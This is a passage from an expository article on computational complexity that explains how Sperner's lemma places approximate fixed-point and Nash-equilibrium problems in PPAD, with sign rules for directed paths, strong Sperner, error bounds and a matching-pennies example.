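| (2,1) | 000, 010, 110 | 0, 2, 1 | up to the cube |
| (2,1,3) | 000, 010, 110, 111 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | replace 110 |
| (2,3,1) | 000, 010, 011, 111 | 0, 2, 2, 1 | replace 010 |
| (3,2,1) | 000, 001, 011, 111 | 0, 3, 2, 1 | stop |

On a larger grid, the path can also come back down through a door in the bottom face. It then continues through the lower-dimensional simplices until it reaches another door leading up.

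### Which way the path runs

Deng and colleagues count doors modulo 2 in higher dimensions, which proves the lemma but doesn't give the paths a direction. Proving membership in PPAD requires directed paths, as it did in the plane, but left and right can no longer define the direction.

The sign of a list of distinct numbers is +1 if an even number of swaps puts it in increasing order, and −1 if an odd number does. To find the sign of a door, take the k-dimensional simplex on one side of it. List the colours of its vertices v₀, …, vₖ in that order, but write k for the vertex opposite the door, whatever its colour. Each number from 0 to k then appears once. The sign of the door is the sign of the simplex's ordering times the sign of this colour list. The door is an entrance if its sign is +1 and an exit if its sign is −1.

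The orientation lemma says that these signs direct every path consistently. It has three parts.

**A simplex with two doors has one entrance and one exit.** Suppose vᵢ and vⱼ both have colour c. The list for the door opposite vᵢ has k in position i and c in position j, and the list for the door opposite vⱼ has c in position i and k in position j. The lists differ by one swap and the ordering of the simplex is the same for both, so the doors have opposite signs.

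A door between two k-dimensional simplices is an exit from one and an entrance to the other. If the replaced vertex is neither first nor last, the neighbour's ordering differs by one swap, and the new vertex takes the old one's position. The colour list is therefore unchanged, and the product changes sign. If the replaced vertex is v₀, the first of the k entries in the ordering moves to the end, which takes k − 1 swaps. The new vertex comes last, so the entry k in the colour list moves from the front to the end, past k other entries. The total is 2k − 1 swaps, which is odd, so the product again changes sign. Replacing vₖ reverses this move, so the product changes sign in that case too.

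The path keeps its direction when it changes dimension. Let R be a panchromatic simplex in Fₖ₋₁, and let T be the k-dimensional simplex above it. Adding k to the end of R's ordering gives the ordering of T, and adding k to the end of R's colour list gives the colour list of T for the door R. Adding the largest number at the end of a list does not change its sign, so R's own door has the same sign as the door from R to T. If that sign is +1, the path enters R and goes up into T, and if it is −1, the path comes down from T and leaves through R's door.

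The tetrahedron with ordering (2,1,3) in the example illustrates the rule. Its ordering has sign −1. The path enters through the face opposite 111, where the colour list is 0, 2, 1, 3, also with sign −1, so the product is +1. It leaves through the face opposite 110, where the list is 0, 2, 3, 1, with sign +1, so the product is −1. At the start, the edge from 000 to 100 has ordering (1) and colour list 0, 1, both with sign +1. The path therefore leads away from the corner, as End of the Line requires.

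In the plane, this rule agrees with the earlier rule of keeping colour 0 on the left. In any dimension, panchromatic simplices whose door is an entrance are sinks, and they outnumber those whose door is an exit by exactly one.

The signs are a shortcut for computing the sign of a determinant. In *PPAD-completeness of polyhedral versions of Sperner's Lemma*, Király and Pap direct the paths on the surface of a polytope by the sign of the determinant of the vectors from a fixed interior point to the vertices, taken in order of colour. In the standard triangulation, the determinant of the steps from v₀ to vₖ is the sign of the ordering, and rearranging the vertices by colour multiplies it by the sign of the colour list.

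The dimension can affect the sign that determines whether a door is an entrance or an exit. The construction in *The Hairy Ball Problem is PPAD-Complete* has two known doors on its boundary, each the reflection of the other through the centre. This reflection multiplies a k-dimensional determinant by (−1)ᵏ, so both doors are entrances when k is even, but one is an entrance and the other an exit when k is odd.

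### When the dimension is part of the input

The End of the Line circuits S and P take as input the name of a node, which consists of k, a base point and an ordering. They compute the vertices, run the colouring circuit on each, find the entrance or exit, and then apply the neighbour rule or change dimension. The all-zeros string is the name of the corner F₀.

Each step needs at most d + 1 colours and a number of comparisons that grows roughly as d², so the work per step is polynomial in d and in the number of digits of n. The proof therefore covers both Papadimitriou's theorem, which puts the problem in PPAD for each fixed dimension, and the version in which d is part of the input. Reductions from games need the second version, because the number of dimensions grows with the number of players and strategies.

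When the dimension d is part of the input, a small cube is no longer a suitable answer, because it can have too many corners for anyone to check all their colours. In 98 dimensions, it has 2⁹⁸ corners, or about 3 × 10²⁹. The answer must instead be the d + 1 vertices of a panchromatic simplex.

*The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis, 2022) defines high-dimensional SPERNER on a grid with 2ˡ points along each side, where a Boolean circuit computes the colours. The circuit may break the boundary rules, but any point where it does also counts as a solution. A point breaks a rule if it has colour i and xᵢ = 0, or if it has colour 0 and some xᵢ has its largest value. Every circuit is therefore a valid input with at least one solution.

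This version reduces to the one with legal colours. The reduction replaces illegal colours as in 2D-SPERNER, finds a panchromatic simplex in the corrected colouring, and runs the original circuit on the simplex's d + 1 vertices. If any vertex had an illegal colour, the reduction returns that vertex as a violation. Otherwise the simplex is also panchromatic in the original colouring.

A reduction to high-dimensional SPERNER can either use a colouring that always obeys the rules or turn any violation into a solution of the original problem. Many later proofs cite SPERNER's membership in PPAD without repeating the path argument. For example, *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2023) does this for an equilibrium problem in online advertising.

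### Strong Sperner

A single colour gives little information about a point in a high-dimensional grid. In the strong Sperner problem, each point of a d-dimensional grid instead has d labels, one for each coordinate. Coordinates run from 1 to M, and a circuit computes the labels, each +1 or −1. Label i must be +1 wherever xᵢ = 1 and −1 wherever xᵢ = M. The task is to find d points, no two of which differ by more than 1 in any coordinate, such that for every i, label i is +1 at one of the points and −1 at another. The dimension d must be at least 2, since a single point cannot have both values of a label.

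We can think of label i as the direction in which a function moves the point along coordinate i, with +1 for up and −1 for down. The boundary conditions then mean that the function never moves a point out of the cube.

The cubical version of Sperner's lemma is older than its use in complexity theory. Kuhn asked whether the lemma had an analogue for cubes, which are trivial to subdivide, and proved one in which the vertices of a single simplex together take both values of every label. *Cubes and cubical chains and cochains in combinatorial topology* finds his lemma very close to earlier results of Henri Lebesgue, which Kuhn apparently did not know. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) introduced the search problem as HighD-BiSperner, in which boundary violations count as solutions, and *Pure-Circuit* (2022) called it StrongSperner.

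Strong Sperner reduces to high-dimensional SPERNER. The reduction gives a point colour 0 if all its labels are +1, and otherwise the smallest i for which label i is −1. A point with xᵢ = 1 cannot get colour i, and a point with xᵢ = M cannot get colour 0, so after a shift of coordinates the colouring satisfies the cube's rules. In a panchromatic simplex, the vertex with colour 0 has +1 for every label, and the vertex with colour i has −1 for label i, so both values of every label appear among the d + 1 vertices.

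That is one point too many, but one can always be dropped. The vertex with colour d has +1 for every label except the last. If some vertex with a colour from 1 to d − 1 has +1 for the last label, the vertex with colour 0 can be dropped. Otherwise, all those vertices have −1 for the last label, and the vertex with colour d can be dropped.

The converse fails, because a solution to strong Sperner need not contain all the colours. Two neighbouring points are enough if one has only +1 labels and the other only −1 labels. When M = 2, the corners (1, …, 1) and (2, …, 2) are such a pair, so the problem is trivial.

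*Pure-Circuit* shows that strong Sperner becomes PPAD-hard on larger grids, either when d = 2 and M is exponentially large or when d grows and M stays polynomial in the length of the input. The paper then uses strong Sperner to prove that the Pure-Circuit problem, which asks for values that satisfy every gate of a circuit, is also PPAD-hard. Hansen, Li and Nie (2026), in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, revisit that proof to show that a restricted version of the circuit problem is still hard, and they use this version to prove a hardness result about advertising auctions. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, use the high-dimensional form of strong Sperner with M constant, and prove that an algorithm must look up at least exponentially many labels to solve it.

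## How does finding a fixed point reduce to finding a panchromatic simplex?

Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Triangles, cubes and the space of strategy profiles of a game all meet these conditions. A ring is not convex because it has a hole, and rotating it by a quarter turn leaves no point fixed.

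Brouwer's fixed-point theorem follows from Sperner's lemma if we colour each point by a direction in which the function moves it. The same colouring reduces the search for an approximate fixed point to SPERNER.

### Colouring points by direction

The simplex here is the set of points x = (x₁, …, xₖ) whose coordinates are nonnegative and sum to 1. It has dimension k − 1 and k corners, with xᵢ = 1 at corner i. The colours now run from 1 to k. Let f be a continuous function from the simplex to itself, and let fᵢ(x) be the i-th coordinate of f(x). The colour of x is the smallest i for which xᵢ > 0 and fᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ.

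Such an i always exists. Otherwise, fᵢ(x) would be greater than xᵢ for every i with xᵢ > 0. Those xᵢ add up to 1, so the corresponding fᵢ(x) would add up to more than 1. This is impossible, because the coordinates of f(x) are nonnegative and add up to 1.

The result is a Sperner colouring. A point can have colour i only if xᵢ > 0, and xᵢ = 0 on every face that does not contain corner i. A vertex on a face therefore takes only the colours of that face's corners.

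Roughgarden colours each point x by a coordinate that f strictly decreases, which exists everywhere except at fixed points. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, also uses the strict inequality and adds a separate rule for fixed points. The weak inequality fᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ covers fixed points without a separate rule, but it needs the condition xᵢ > 0. Otherwise a point with xᵢ = fᵢ(x) = 0 could take colour i, which its face forbids.

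For example, let f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂, x₃, x₁), which rotates the triangle by a third of a turn. On the grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/4, with corner 1 at the bottom left, corner 2 at the bottom right and corner 3 at the top, the colours are:

```
        3
       1 3
      1 1 2
     1 1 2 2
    1 1 1 2 2
```

The only panchromatic triangle has vertices (0, 1/4, 3/4), (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). The only fixed point of f is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which lies outside this triangle because x₃ is at least 1/2 everywhere in it. As Etessami and Yannakakis point out, a panchromatic simplex need not contain a fixed point. It does contain approximate fixed points, whose accuracy depends on the size of the simplex.

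### The error bound

Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. If x and y differ by at most δ in every coordinate, then f(x) and f(y) differ by at most Lδ in every coordinate. Take a panchromatic simplex of diameter δ, so that any two of its points differ by at most δ in every coordinate. Let y be any point in it, and let v be the vertex with colour i. Then

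fᵢ(y) − yᵢ = [fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(v)] + [fᵢ(v) − vᵢ] + [vᵢ − yᵢ] ≤ Lδ + 0 + δ = (L + 1)δ.

The middle term is at most 0 because v has colour i. The simplex has a vertex of every colour, so no coordinate of y rises by more than (L + 1)δ.

The coordinates of y and of f(y) both add up to 1, so whatever one coordinate loses, the other k − 1 must gain. No coordinate can therefore fall by more than (k − 1)(L + 1)δ. For k ≥ 2, this larger number bounds the change in either direction:

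|fᵢ(y) − yᵢ| ≤ (k − 1)(L + 1)δ for every i.

A triangular grid with n subdivisions per side has δ = 1/n. With k = 3, L = 3 and a target error of 0.01, the bound requires 2 × 4/n ≤ 0.01. The smallest such n is 800, which gives 640,000 small triangles.

The rotation has L = 1, so 400 subdivisions are enough. The panchromatic triangle then has vertices (133, 133, 134), (132, 134, 134) and (132, 133, 135), all divided by 400. It still does not contain the fixed point, but f changes no coordinate of any point in it by more than 3/400, or 0.0075.

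In higher dimensions, the standard triangulation of the cube also works for the simplex. Let tⱼ be n times the sum of the coordinates of x after the j-th. Then n ≥ t₁ ≥ … ≥ tₖ₋₁ ≥ 0, which defines one of the large simplices that the standard triangulation divides. The path argument still works with the same neighbour rule and signs, but the faces where the last coordinates of x are 0 replace the faces Fₖ of the cube. Each coordinate of x is 1/n times the difference between two consecutive t's (with n before the first and 0 after the last), and that difference varies by at most 1 within a small simplex. Each small simplex therefore has diameter 1/n in every dimension.

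### Cubes and other domains

For a function on a cube, the strong Sperner problem gives a better bound. Let label i of a point be −1 if xᵢ > 0 and fᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ, and +1 otherwise. The boundary conditions hold because f never maps a point out of the cube. For every i, a solution includes a point where f does not increase coordinate i and a point where f does not decrease it. Comparing y with these two points gives |fᵢ(y) − yᵢ| ≤ (L + 1)δ, without the factor k − 1. Farina proves a bound of this form for one corner of a three-coloured triangle in a square.

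Etessami and Yannakakis extend the reduction to any bounded polytope D described by linear inequalities. They put D inside a box and construct a map on the box that leaves points of D in place and pulls every other point into D, towards a central point. (If D has a lower dimension than the box, they first project onto the flat space that contains D.) Applying this map and then f gives a function on the box with the same fixed points as f.

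An approximate fixed point y of the combined function may lie slightly outside D, so the reduction returns the image of y, which is always in D. If the combined function has Lipschitz constant L′, then f moves this image at most L′ times as far as the combined function moves y.

### An exponentially fine grid with short names

An error of 2⁻ᵐ on the simplex requires dividing each edge into about n = (k − 1)(L + 1)2ᵐ parts. Each coordinate of a grid point has the form i/n, where i is a whole number from 0 to n. Although n is exponential in m, writing i takes only about m + log₂(k − 1) + log₂(L + 1) bits, which is roughly m when k and L are small. With k = 3, L = 3 and m = 100, n is 2¹⁰³. The grid then has about 10⁶² small triangles, but 104 bits are enough for each coordinate.

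The reduction constructs a SPERNER instance without listing the grid. The instance consists of n and a circuit that computes the colour of a given grid point by evaluating f there and comparing coordinates. Given a panchromatic simplex that solves this instance, the reduction returns one of its vertices as the approximate fixed point. Both steps take polynomial time.

For k = 2, the simplex is a line segment with colour 1 at one end and colour 2 at the other. Binary search finds two neighbours with different colours in about m steps when L is small. Goldberg notes that this method does not work efficiently in two dimensions.

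Herbert Scarf used the path in an algorithm for finding approximate fixed points, summarised in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008). The algorithm leaves each simplex by the door it did not enter through, so it has to record which door it entered. The circuits in End of the Line keep no such record. Etessami and Yannakakis explain that adding one bit to each node to record the entrance would not help. It would double the number of nodes and create a second copy of the starting simplex, an end of a path that is easy to find but useless as an answer, and the signs avoid this problem.

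### What the function has to satisfy

Etessami and Yannakakis state two conditions under which finding an approximate fixed point is in PPAD:

- **Polynomial computability.** The domain is a polytope that can be computed from the input in polynomial time. For a rational point x, f(x) is also rational, and computing it takes time polynomial in the lengths of the input and of x.
- **Polynomial continuity.** For every rational ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 with polynomially many bits such that points less than δ apart have images less than ε apart.

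A Lipschitz constant L with polynomially many bits is enough for polynomial continuity, so L can be exponentially large. A function can also be polynomially continuous without a Lipschitz constant. The slope of the square root function is unbounded near 0, but δ = ε² works and has only about twice as many bits as ε.

A function can be easy to compute and still be too steep for anyone to write down an approximate fixed point. Let f map the interval from 0 to 1 to itself, with value 1 to the left of 1/3 and 0 to the right, except on a tiny stretch around 1/3, where it falls in a straight line with slope −2^(2¹⁰⁰) and equals 1/2 at 1/3. This f is easy to compute because, for any x short enough to write down, f(x) is 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on whether x is below, equal to or above 1/3. But any point that f moves by at most 0.1 must lie on the steep stretch and cannot be 1/3 itself. If such a point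 is rational, its denominator has more than 2¹⁰⁰ binary digits.

### BROUWER as a search problem

Defining a search problem requires deciding how the input describes f. Papadimitriou knew of no simple way to enumerate the programs that compute continuous functions, so his problem BROUWER specifies f only on a grid. The input is a number n and a machine that returns a displacement of size at most 1/n² for each point of a cubical grid with spacing 1/n. If a displacement is too large or leads out of the cube, the machine replaces it with 0. The task is to find a fixed point of the continuous function obtained by interpolating over a standard triangulation.

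Papadimitriou's one-sentence proof that BROUWER is in PPAD is that the proof of Brouwer's theorem reduces the problem to SPERNER. Etessami and Yannakakis detailed the reduction for approximate fixed points and used a further argument for exact fixed points of piecewise-linear functions such as this one.

In the version of the fixed-point problem used in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, the input is a Lipschitz constant L, an error γ and a machine that computes an L-Lipschitz function on the cube. The task is to find a point that the function moves by less than γ. The machine needs a time limit, so the paper defines a separate problem for each exponent c, in which the machine takes at most sᶜ steps on an input of length s.

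This version also relies on a promise that the function is L-Lipschitz. Describing the function by a linear arithmetic circuit is one way to avoid this promise. Such a circuit can add numbers, take maxima and minima, and multiply by constants, but it cannot multiply two computed values. Papadimitriou and colleagues note that a circuit of size s has a Lipschitz constant of at most exp(s²), which takes only about 1.44s² bits to write.

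*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) avoids the promise by also accepting as a solution any pair of points that violates the Lipschitz condition, and shows that the problem is still in PPAD. Such a pair can be found because the proof of the error bound relies only on comparing f(y) with the values of f at the vertices of the simplex. If f moves y farther than the bound allows, then y and one of those vertices must violate the condition, and checking each vertex in turn finds the pair.

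### The limit that no algorithm computes

Brouwer's theorem states that an exact fixed point exists, so its proof needs one more step. The proof takes a sequence of finer and finer triangulations and chooses a point from a panchromatic simplex in each. The large simplex is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of these points converges to a point x. The vertices with colour i in the same simplices also converge to x, and continuity gives fᵢ(x) ≤ xᵢ for every i. The coordinates of x and of f(x) each add up to 1, so every inequality is an equality and x is a fixed point.

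No algorithm can carry out this step in general. The panchromatic simplices may jump back and forth between different fixed points, and no finite number of them shows which to keep. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, describes a function on the square, due to Baigger, that a computer can evaluate to any precision even though none of its fixed points is computable. (A point is computable if some program can approximate its coordinates to any precision.)

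The construction starts with a list of rectangles that together contain every computable point of the square, but not every point. At each stage, the function moves the points well inside the rectangles listed so far, and it moves points near the edge of this region towards a target. The targets converge to a noncomputable point. Every computable point is eventually well inside the region, so the function moves it. The direction of movement has to turn continuously from one target to the next, which requires two dimensions. On an interval, every computable function has a computable fixed point.

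*Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (Brattka, Le Roux and colleagues, 2012) shows that knowing a Lipschitz constant above 1 does not make exact fixed points easier to find. Approximate fixed points can still be found, even for Baigger's function. For any given ε, searching a fine enough grid finds a point that the function moves by less than ε, although this point may be far from every fixed point. For functions that come from finite games, however, Etessami and Yannakakis note that algorithms can approximate the actual equilibria in finite time.

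### Are the lemma and the theorem equivalent?

Minagawa (2025), in *On the (In)equivalence of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem and Sperner's Lemma*, uses the one-dimensional versions to argue that the theorem and the lemma are not equivalent. Mathematicians often call them equivalent because each has a proof that uses the other. In one dimension, the lemma says that a row of points that starts with colour 0 and ends with colour 1 contains two neighbours with different colours. To derive this from Brouwer's theorem, Minagawa defines a function that moves each point with colour 0 one step to the right and each point with colour 1 one step to the left, and interpolates between the points. If all neighbours had the same colour, this function would have no fixed point.

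Deriving Brouwer's theorem from Sperner's lemma also requires the completeness of the real numbers, which means that they have no gaps. If the only numbers were the rationals, the lemma would still hold, because it concerns a finite row of points, but the theorem would fail. For example, take the function on the rationals from 1 to 2 that equals 2 below √2 and 1 above it. It is continuous, because it jumps only at √2, which is not rational, but it has no fixed point.

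Minagawa also cites results from reverse mathematics, the study of which axioms a theorem requires. RCA₀, a weak axiom system that roughly corresponds to computable mathematics, is strong enough to prove Sperner's lemma and Brouwer's theorem for an interval, but not Brouwer's theorem for a square.

Minagawa's function on the rationals moves every point by more than 0.4, so it does not even have a good approximate fixed point. It has no Lipschitz constant, because two rationals on opposite sides of √2 can be arbitrarily close while their images are 1 apart. Completeness rules out such a function over the real numbers. It ensures that every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is uniformly continuous, so some grid is always fine enough. Completeness also guarantees that the limit in Brouwer's proof exists. The reduction to SPERNER needs neither guarantee, because the Lipschitz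 constant L determines how fine the grid must be and the answer is a grid point. The reduction therefore works over the rationals alone for functions that have a known Lipschitz constant and map rational points to rational points.

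## How does this put approximate Nash equilibrium in PPAD?

Nash's 1950 proof maps each profile to a set of profiles, so it does not fit the reduction from fixed points to SPERNER. His 1951 proof uses an ordinary continuous function and Brouwer's theorem. In a 2005 report, Daskalakis and colleagues treated it as known that approximate equilibrium is in PPAD and credited the result to Papadimitriou. In the 2009 version, they credited him with the two-player case and gave a full proof for any number of players.

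Suppose there are r players with n pure strategies each, and all payoffs lie between 0 and U. If a player has negative payoffs, we can add a constant to all of that player's payoffs without changing the equilibria.

### Nash's function

Take a profile x and one of the players. Let xⱼ be the probability that the player gives to strategy j, let vⱼ be the expected payoff from playing j for certain while the others keep to x, and let v be the player's current expected payoff. The gain of strategy j is gⱼ = max(0, vⱼ − v), and G is the sum of the n gains. Nash's function f replaces each xⱼ with

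(xⱼ + gⱼ) / (1 + G),

and it does this for all the players at once. It adds weight to every strategy that would have paid more than the player's current mix, then rescales so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

At an equilibrium all the gains are 0, so f leaves the profile unchanged. Conversely, suppose f(x) = x. Rearranging the formula gives xⱼG = gⱼ for every j. Because v is an average of the payoffs of the strategies in use, at least one of those strategies has a payoff of at most v. That strategy has xⱼ > 0 and gⱼ = 0, so G = 0. Therefore no pure strategy gives the player a payoff greater than v. This holds for every player, so x is an equilibrium.

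In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads with probability 1. The row player wins and cannot gain by switching, so f does not change the row player's strategy. The column player gets 0 and would get 1 by showing tails, so the gain of tails is 1. The column player's new probabilities are (1 + 0)/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for heads and (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for tails.

Applying f repeatedly does not lead to the equilibrium, so finding a fixed point of f takes a search. For example, if the row player shows heads with probability 0.6 and the column player with probability 0.5, then f leaves the row player at 0.6 and moves the column player to about 0.45. The new profile is farther from (1/2, 1/2) than the old one.

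### One simplex for each player

Each player's probabilities must sum to 1, so the space of profiles is a product of r simplices, each of dimension n − 1. For matching pennies, it is a product of two line segments, which is a square. For two players with three strategies each, it is a product of two triangles, a four-dimensional solid that is neither a simplex nor a cube.

One could put this space inside a box, as Etessami and Yannakakis do with any polytope. Daskalakis and colleagues instead start from van der Laan and Talman's algorithm in *On the Computation of Fixed Points in the Product Space*, which works directly on the product. Talman (1980) explains in *Variable Dimension Fixed Point Algorithms and Triangulations* why the product needs its own method. The product has dimension r(n − 1), so a small simplex has r(n − 1) + 1 vertices, too few for each of the rn probabilities to have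 its own colour. Ignoring one probability for some of the players would make the numbers match, but it would treat strategies unequally for no good reason. Embedding the product in a single large simplex would add r − 1 dimensions and make the answer less accurate.

From here on, n is the number of strategies per player and d is the number of subdivisions. The grid consists of the profiles whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/d. The move (p, j), with j from 1 to n − 1, shifts a probability of 1/d from player p's strategy j to strategy j + 1. Each small simplex comes from starting at a grid point and making each of the r(n − 1) moves once, in any order that never makes a probability negative. Its vertices are the starting point and the profiles reached after each move.

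This is the standard triangulation again. Its (p, j) coordinate is the number of units of 1/d that player p puts on strategies after the j-th. The move (p, j) adds 1 to this coordinate and leaves the others unchanged, so the same rule for finding neighbours applies, and no probability varies by more than 1/d within a small simplex.

The path starts at the corner where every player uses strategy 1 with certainty. It then runs through faces on which each player p uses only strategies 1 to kₚ + 1, where kₚ can be anything from 0 to n − 1. (The definition printed in the 2009 paper requires every kₚ to be at least 1, which leaves out the starting corner; Talman allows 0.) The set T of moves that stay on such a face consists of (p, 1), …, (p, kₚ) for each player p, and the face has one dimension for each move in T. Starting at the corner is enough to show membership in PPAD, but Talman's algorithm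 can start at any grid point, which helps in practice because a rough answer can serve as the start of a finer search.

### Colours and stopping simplices

Each strategy of each player has its own colour, written (p, j) like the moves. A profile's colour is the strategy whose probability f reduces the most, among all the strategies the players use in that profile. Ties go to the first pair in dictionary order.

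Every profile has a colour. If f reduces any probability, the strategy whose probability it reduces most had positive probability to begin with, so that strategy can be the colour. If f reduces none, it changes none, because each player's changes sum to 0, and any strategy with positive probability can be the colour. A profile never has the colour of a strategy with probability 0, and this replaces Sperner's boundary condition.

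The search is for a p-stopping simplex, whose vertices all have different colours, including all n colours of a single player p. A panchromatic simplex cannot be the goal because, with two or more players, no small simplex has enough vertices to carry all rn colours.

### Why every end of a path is a stopping simplex

For a small simplex on the face with moves T, a door is now a facet whose vertices have the colours in T, one each. The simplex has one more vertex than there are colours in T. If it has all those colours, its remaining vertex either repeats one of them, which gives the simplex two doors, as in the plane, or has some other colour c, which gives it only one.

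On this face each player p uses only strategies up to kₚ + 1, so a new colour c must be (p, kₚ + 1) for some player p. If kₚ + 1 is less than n, adding c to T takes the path up a dimension, and the current simplex becomes a door of exactly one simplex on the larger face. If kₚ + 1 equals n, there is no such face, but the simplex already has player p's colours 1 to n − 1, so the new colour makes it p-stopping.

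A path that reaches a door on the boundary of the face stays within the space of profiles. Some strategy (p, j) has probability 0 all along such a door, so none of the door's vertices has colour (p, j). Together the vertices have every colour in T, so (p, j) is not in T, and j must be kₚ + 1. The door therefore lies on the face one dimension lower where player p's strategy kₚ + 1 also has probability 0, and the path continues there.

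So every simplex on a path has two connections, except the starting corner and the stopping simplices, which each have one. Talman's proof ends here, but End of the Line also requires the connections to have directions. Daskalakis and colleagues describe the pivoting rule as a one-to-one function h that takes a simplex to the next one, and they require both h and its inverse to be computable in polynomial time.

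The sign rule for higher-dimensional cubes provides such an h. Rank the pairs (p, j) in dictionary order. The sign of a door is the sign of the simplex's ordering of moves times the sign of its list of colours, where the vertex opposite the door counts as ranking after all the others. The arguments for two doors of one simplex and for two simplices that share a door still hold. Only the change of dimension needs a further check, because the new colour c may rank in the middle of T rather than at the end. If m pairs in T rank after c, adding c at the end of the ordering multiplies its sign by (−1)ᵐ. In the list of colours, c replaces an entry that ranked last, which also multiplies the sign by (−1)ᵐ. The two factors cancel, so the path keeps its direction.

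The circuit S computes h, and P computes its inverse. Both leave any string that is not on a path unchanged. A simplex that lacks either a successor or a predecessor has only one connection, so it is p-stopping for some p unless it is the starting corner.

### The path in matching pennies

With d = 3, each player's probability of heads is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0. Write RH and RT for the row player's heads and tails, and CH and CT for the column player's. Nash's function gives the sixteen grid points these colours:

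| | Row 1 | Row 2/3 | Row 1/3 | Row 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Column 1** | CH | CH | RT | RT |
| **Column 2/3** | CH | CH | RT | RT |
| **Column 1/3** | RH | RH | CT | CT |
| **Column 0** | RH | RH | CT | CT |

The path starts where both players show heads. Each pair below gives the row player's probability of heads and then the column player's.

| Vertices | Colours | Next step |
|---|---|---|
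| (1, 1) | CH | up: the column player may use tails |
| (1, 1), (1, 2/3) | CH, CH | replace (1, 1) |
| (1, 2/3), (1, 1/3) | CH, RH | up: the row player may use tails |
| (1, 2/3), (1, 1/3), (2/3, 1/3) | CH, RH, RH | replace (1, 1/3) |
| (1, 2/3), (2/3, 2/3), (2/3, 1/3) | CH, CH, RH | replace (1, 2/3) |
| (2/3, 2/3), (2/3, 1/3), (1/3, 1/3) | CH, RH, CT | stop |

The last triangle has both of the column player's colours. The exact equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) happens to lie on one of its sides. At each of its corners, one player could gain 2/9 by deviating and the other 1/9, so even this coarse grid gives a 2/9-approximate equilibrium.

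### How far f moves a point in a stopping simplex

Let λ be a Lipschitz constant for f, measured by the largest change in any probability. In a p-stopping simplex, f does not increase the probability of player p's strategy j at the vertex coloured (p, j). The error bound for a single simplex therefore applies to player p, so at every point in the small simplex, f raises each of that player's probabilities by at most (λ + 1)/d and lowers each by at most (n − 1)(λ + 1)/d.

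The other players' colours may be missing altogether, which is why the colouring rule compares the falls of all the players. At a vertex with one of player p's colours, no probability of any player falls by more than player p's does. Elsewhere in the simplex, then, no probability falls by more than n(λ + 1)/d. Each player's changes sum to 0, so no probability rises by more than n − 1 times that amount. For every point x of the simplex, f therefore changes each probability by at most

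n(n − 1)(λ + 1)/d.

To find λ, suppose that no probability differs by more than δ between two profiles. One can draw a player's pure strategy from both profiles in such a way that the two draws differ with probability at most nδ/2. All r players' draws then agree except with probability at most rnδ/2, so no expected payoff changes by more than Urnδ. Each gain gⱼ is built from a difference of two expected payoffs and changes by at most 2Urnδ, and G, a sum of n gains, changes by at most 2Urn²δ. The fraction (xⱼ + gⱼ)/(1 + G) is never above 1 and its denominator is never below 1, from which it follows that the fraction changes by no more than xⱼ, gⱼ and G do together. Adding up the three changes gives

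λ = 1 + 2Urn(n + 1).

### From a small displacement to a small gain

A profile that f barely moves is an approximate equilibrium, but its error can be much larger than the displacement. Suppose the row player always gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the column player always gets 0. If the row player plays tails with probability t, they could gain t by switching to heads every time. Nash's function reduces the probability of tails from t to t/(1 + t), a change of t²/(1 + t). When t = 0.1, the player could gain 0.1, but f changes the probability by only about 0.009. The change is small because f reduces the probability of a bad strategy in proportion to that probability. A displacement of ε′ therefore cannot guarantee that the most a player could gain by deviating is much smaller than √ε′.

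Daskalakis and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, it never gets worse than this. Suppose f changes no probability by more than ε′, and let ε″ = ε′(1 + nU). Since G is at most nU, the formula for f gives xⱼG ≤ gⱼ + ε″ for every strategy j. Let t be the total probability the player puts on strategies with payoffs below v.

- If t ≥ √ε″/U, add up the inequality over those strategies, all of which have gⱼ = 0. This gives tG ≤ nε″, so G ≤ nU√ε″.
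- If t < √ε″/U, multiply each inequality by xⱼ and add them all up. On the left, the squares of the probabilities sum to at least 1/n. On the right, the sum of the terms xⱼgⱼ is at most tU, because gains above the average v must balance losses below it. This gives G ≤ n(√ε″ + ε″).

In both cases the most that the player can gain by deviating is n(√ε″ + ε″) · max(U, 1).

### Choosing the grid

To get an ε-approximate equilibrium with ε < 1, it is enough to make √ε″ equal to ε/(2n · max(U, 1)). The bound on the gain then becomes (ε/2)(1 + √ε″), which is less than ε. Working backwards gives ε′ and then d. For two players with two strategies each, U = 1 and ε = 0.1, the values are:

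| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 + 2Urn(n + 1) | 25 |
| √ε″ | ε/(2n · max(U, 1)) | 0.025 |
| ε′ | ε″/(1 + nU) | 1/4,800 |
| d | n(n − 1)(λ + 1)/ε′ | 249,600 |

The square of profiles then contains about 125 billion small triangles. Writing down a grid point takes only 18 bits for each player.

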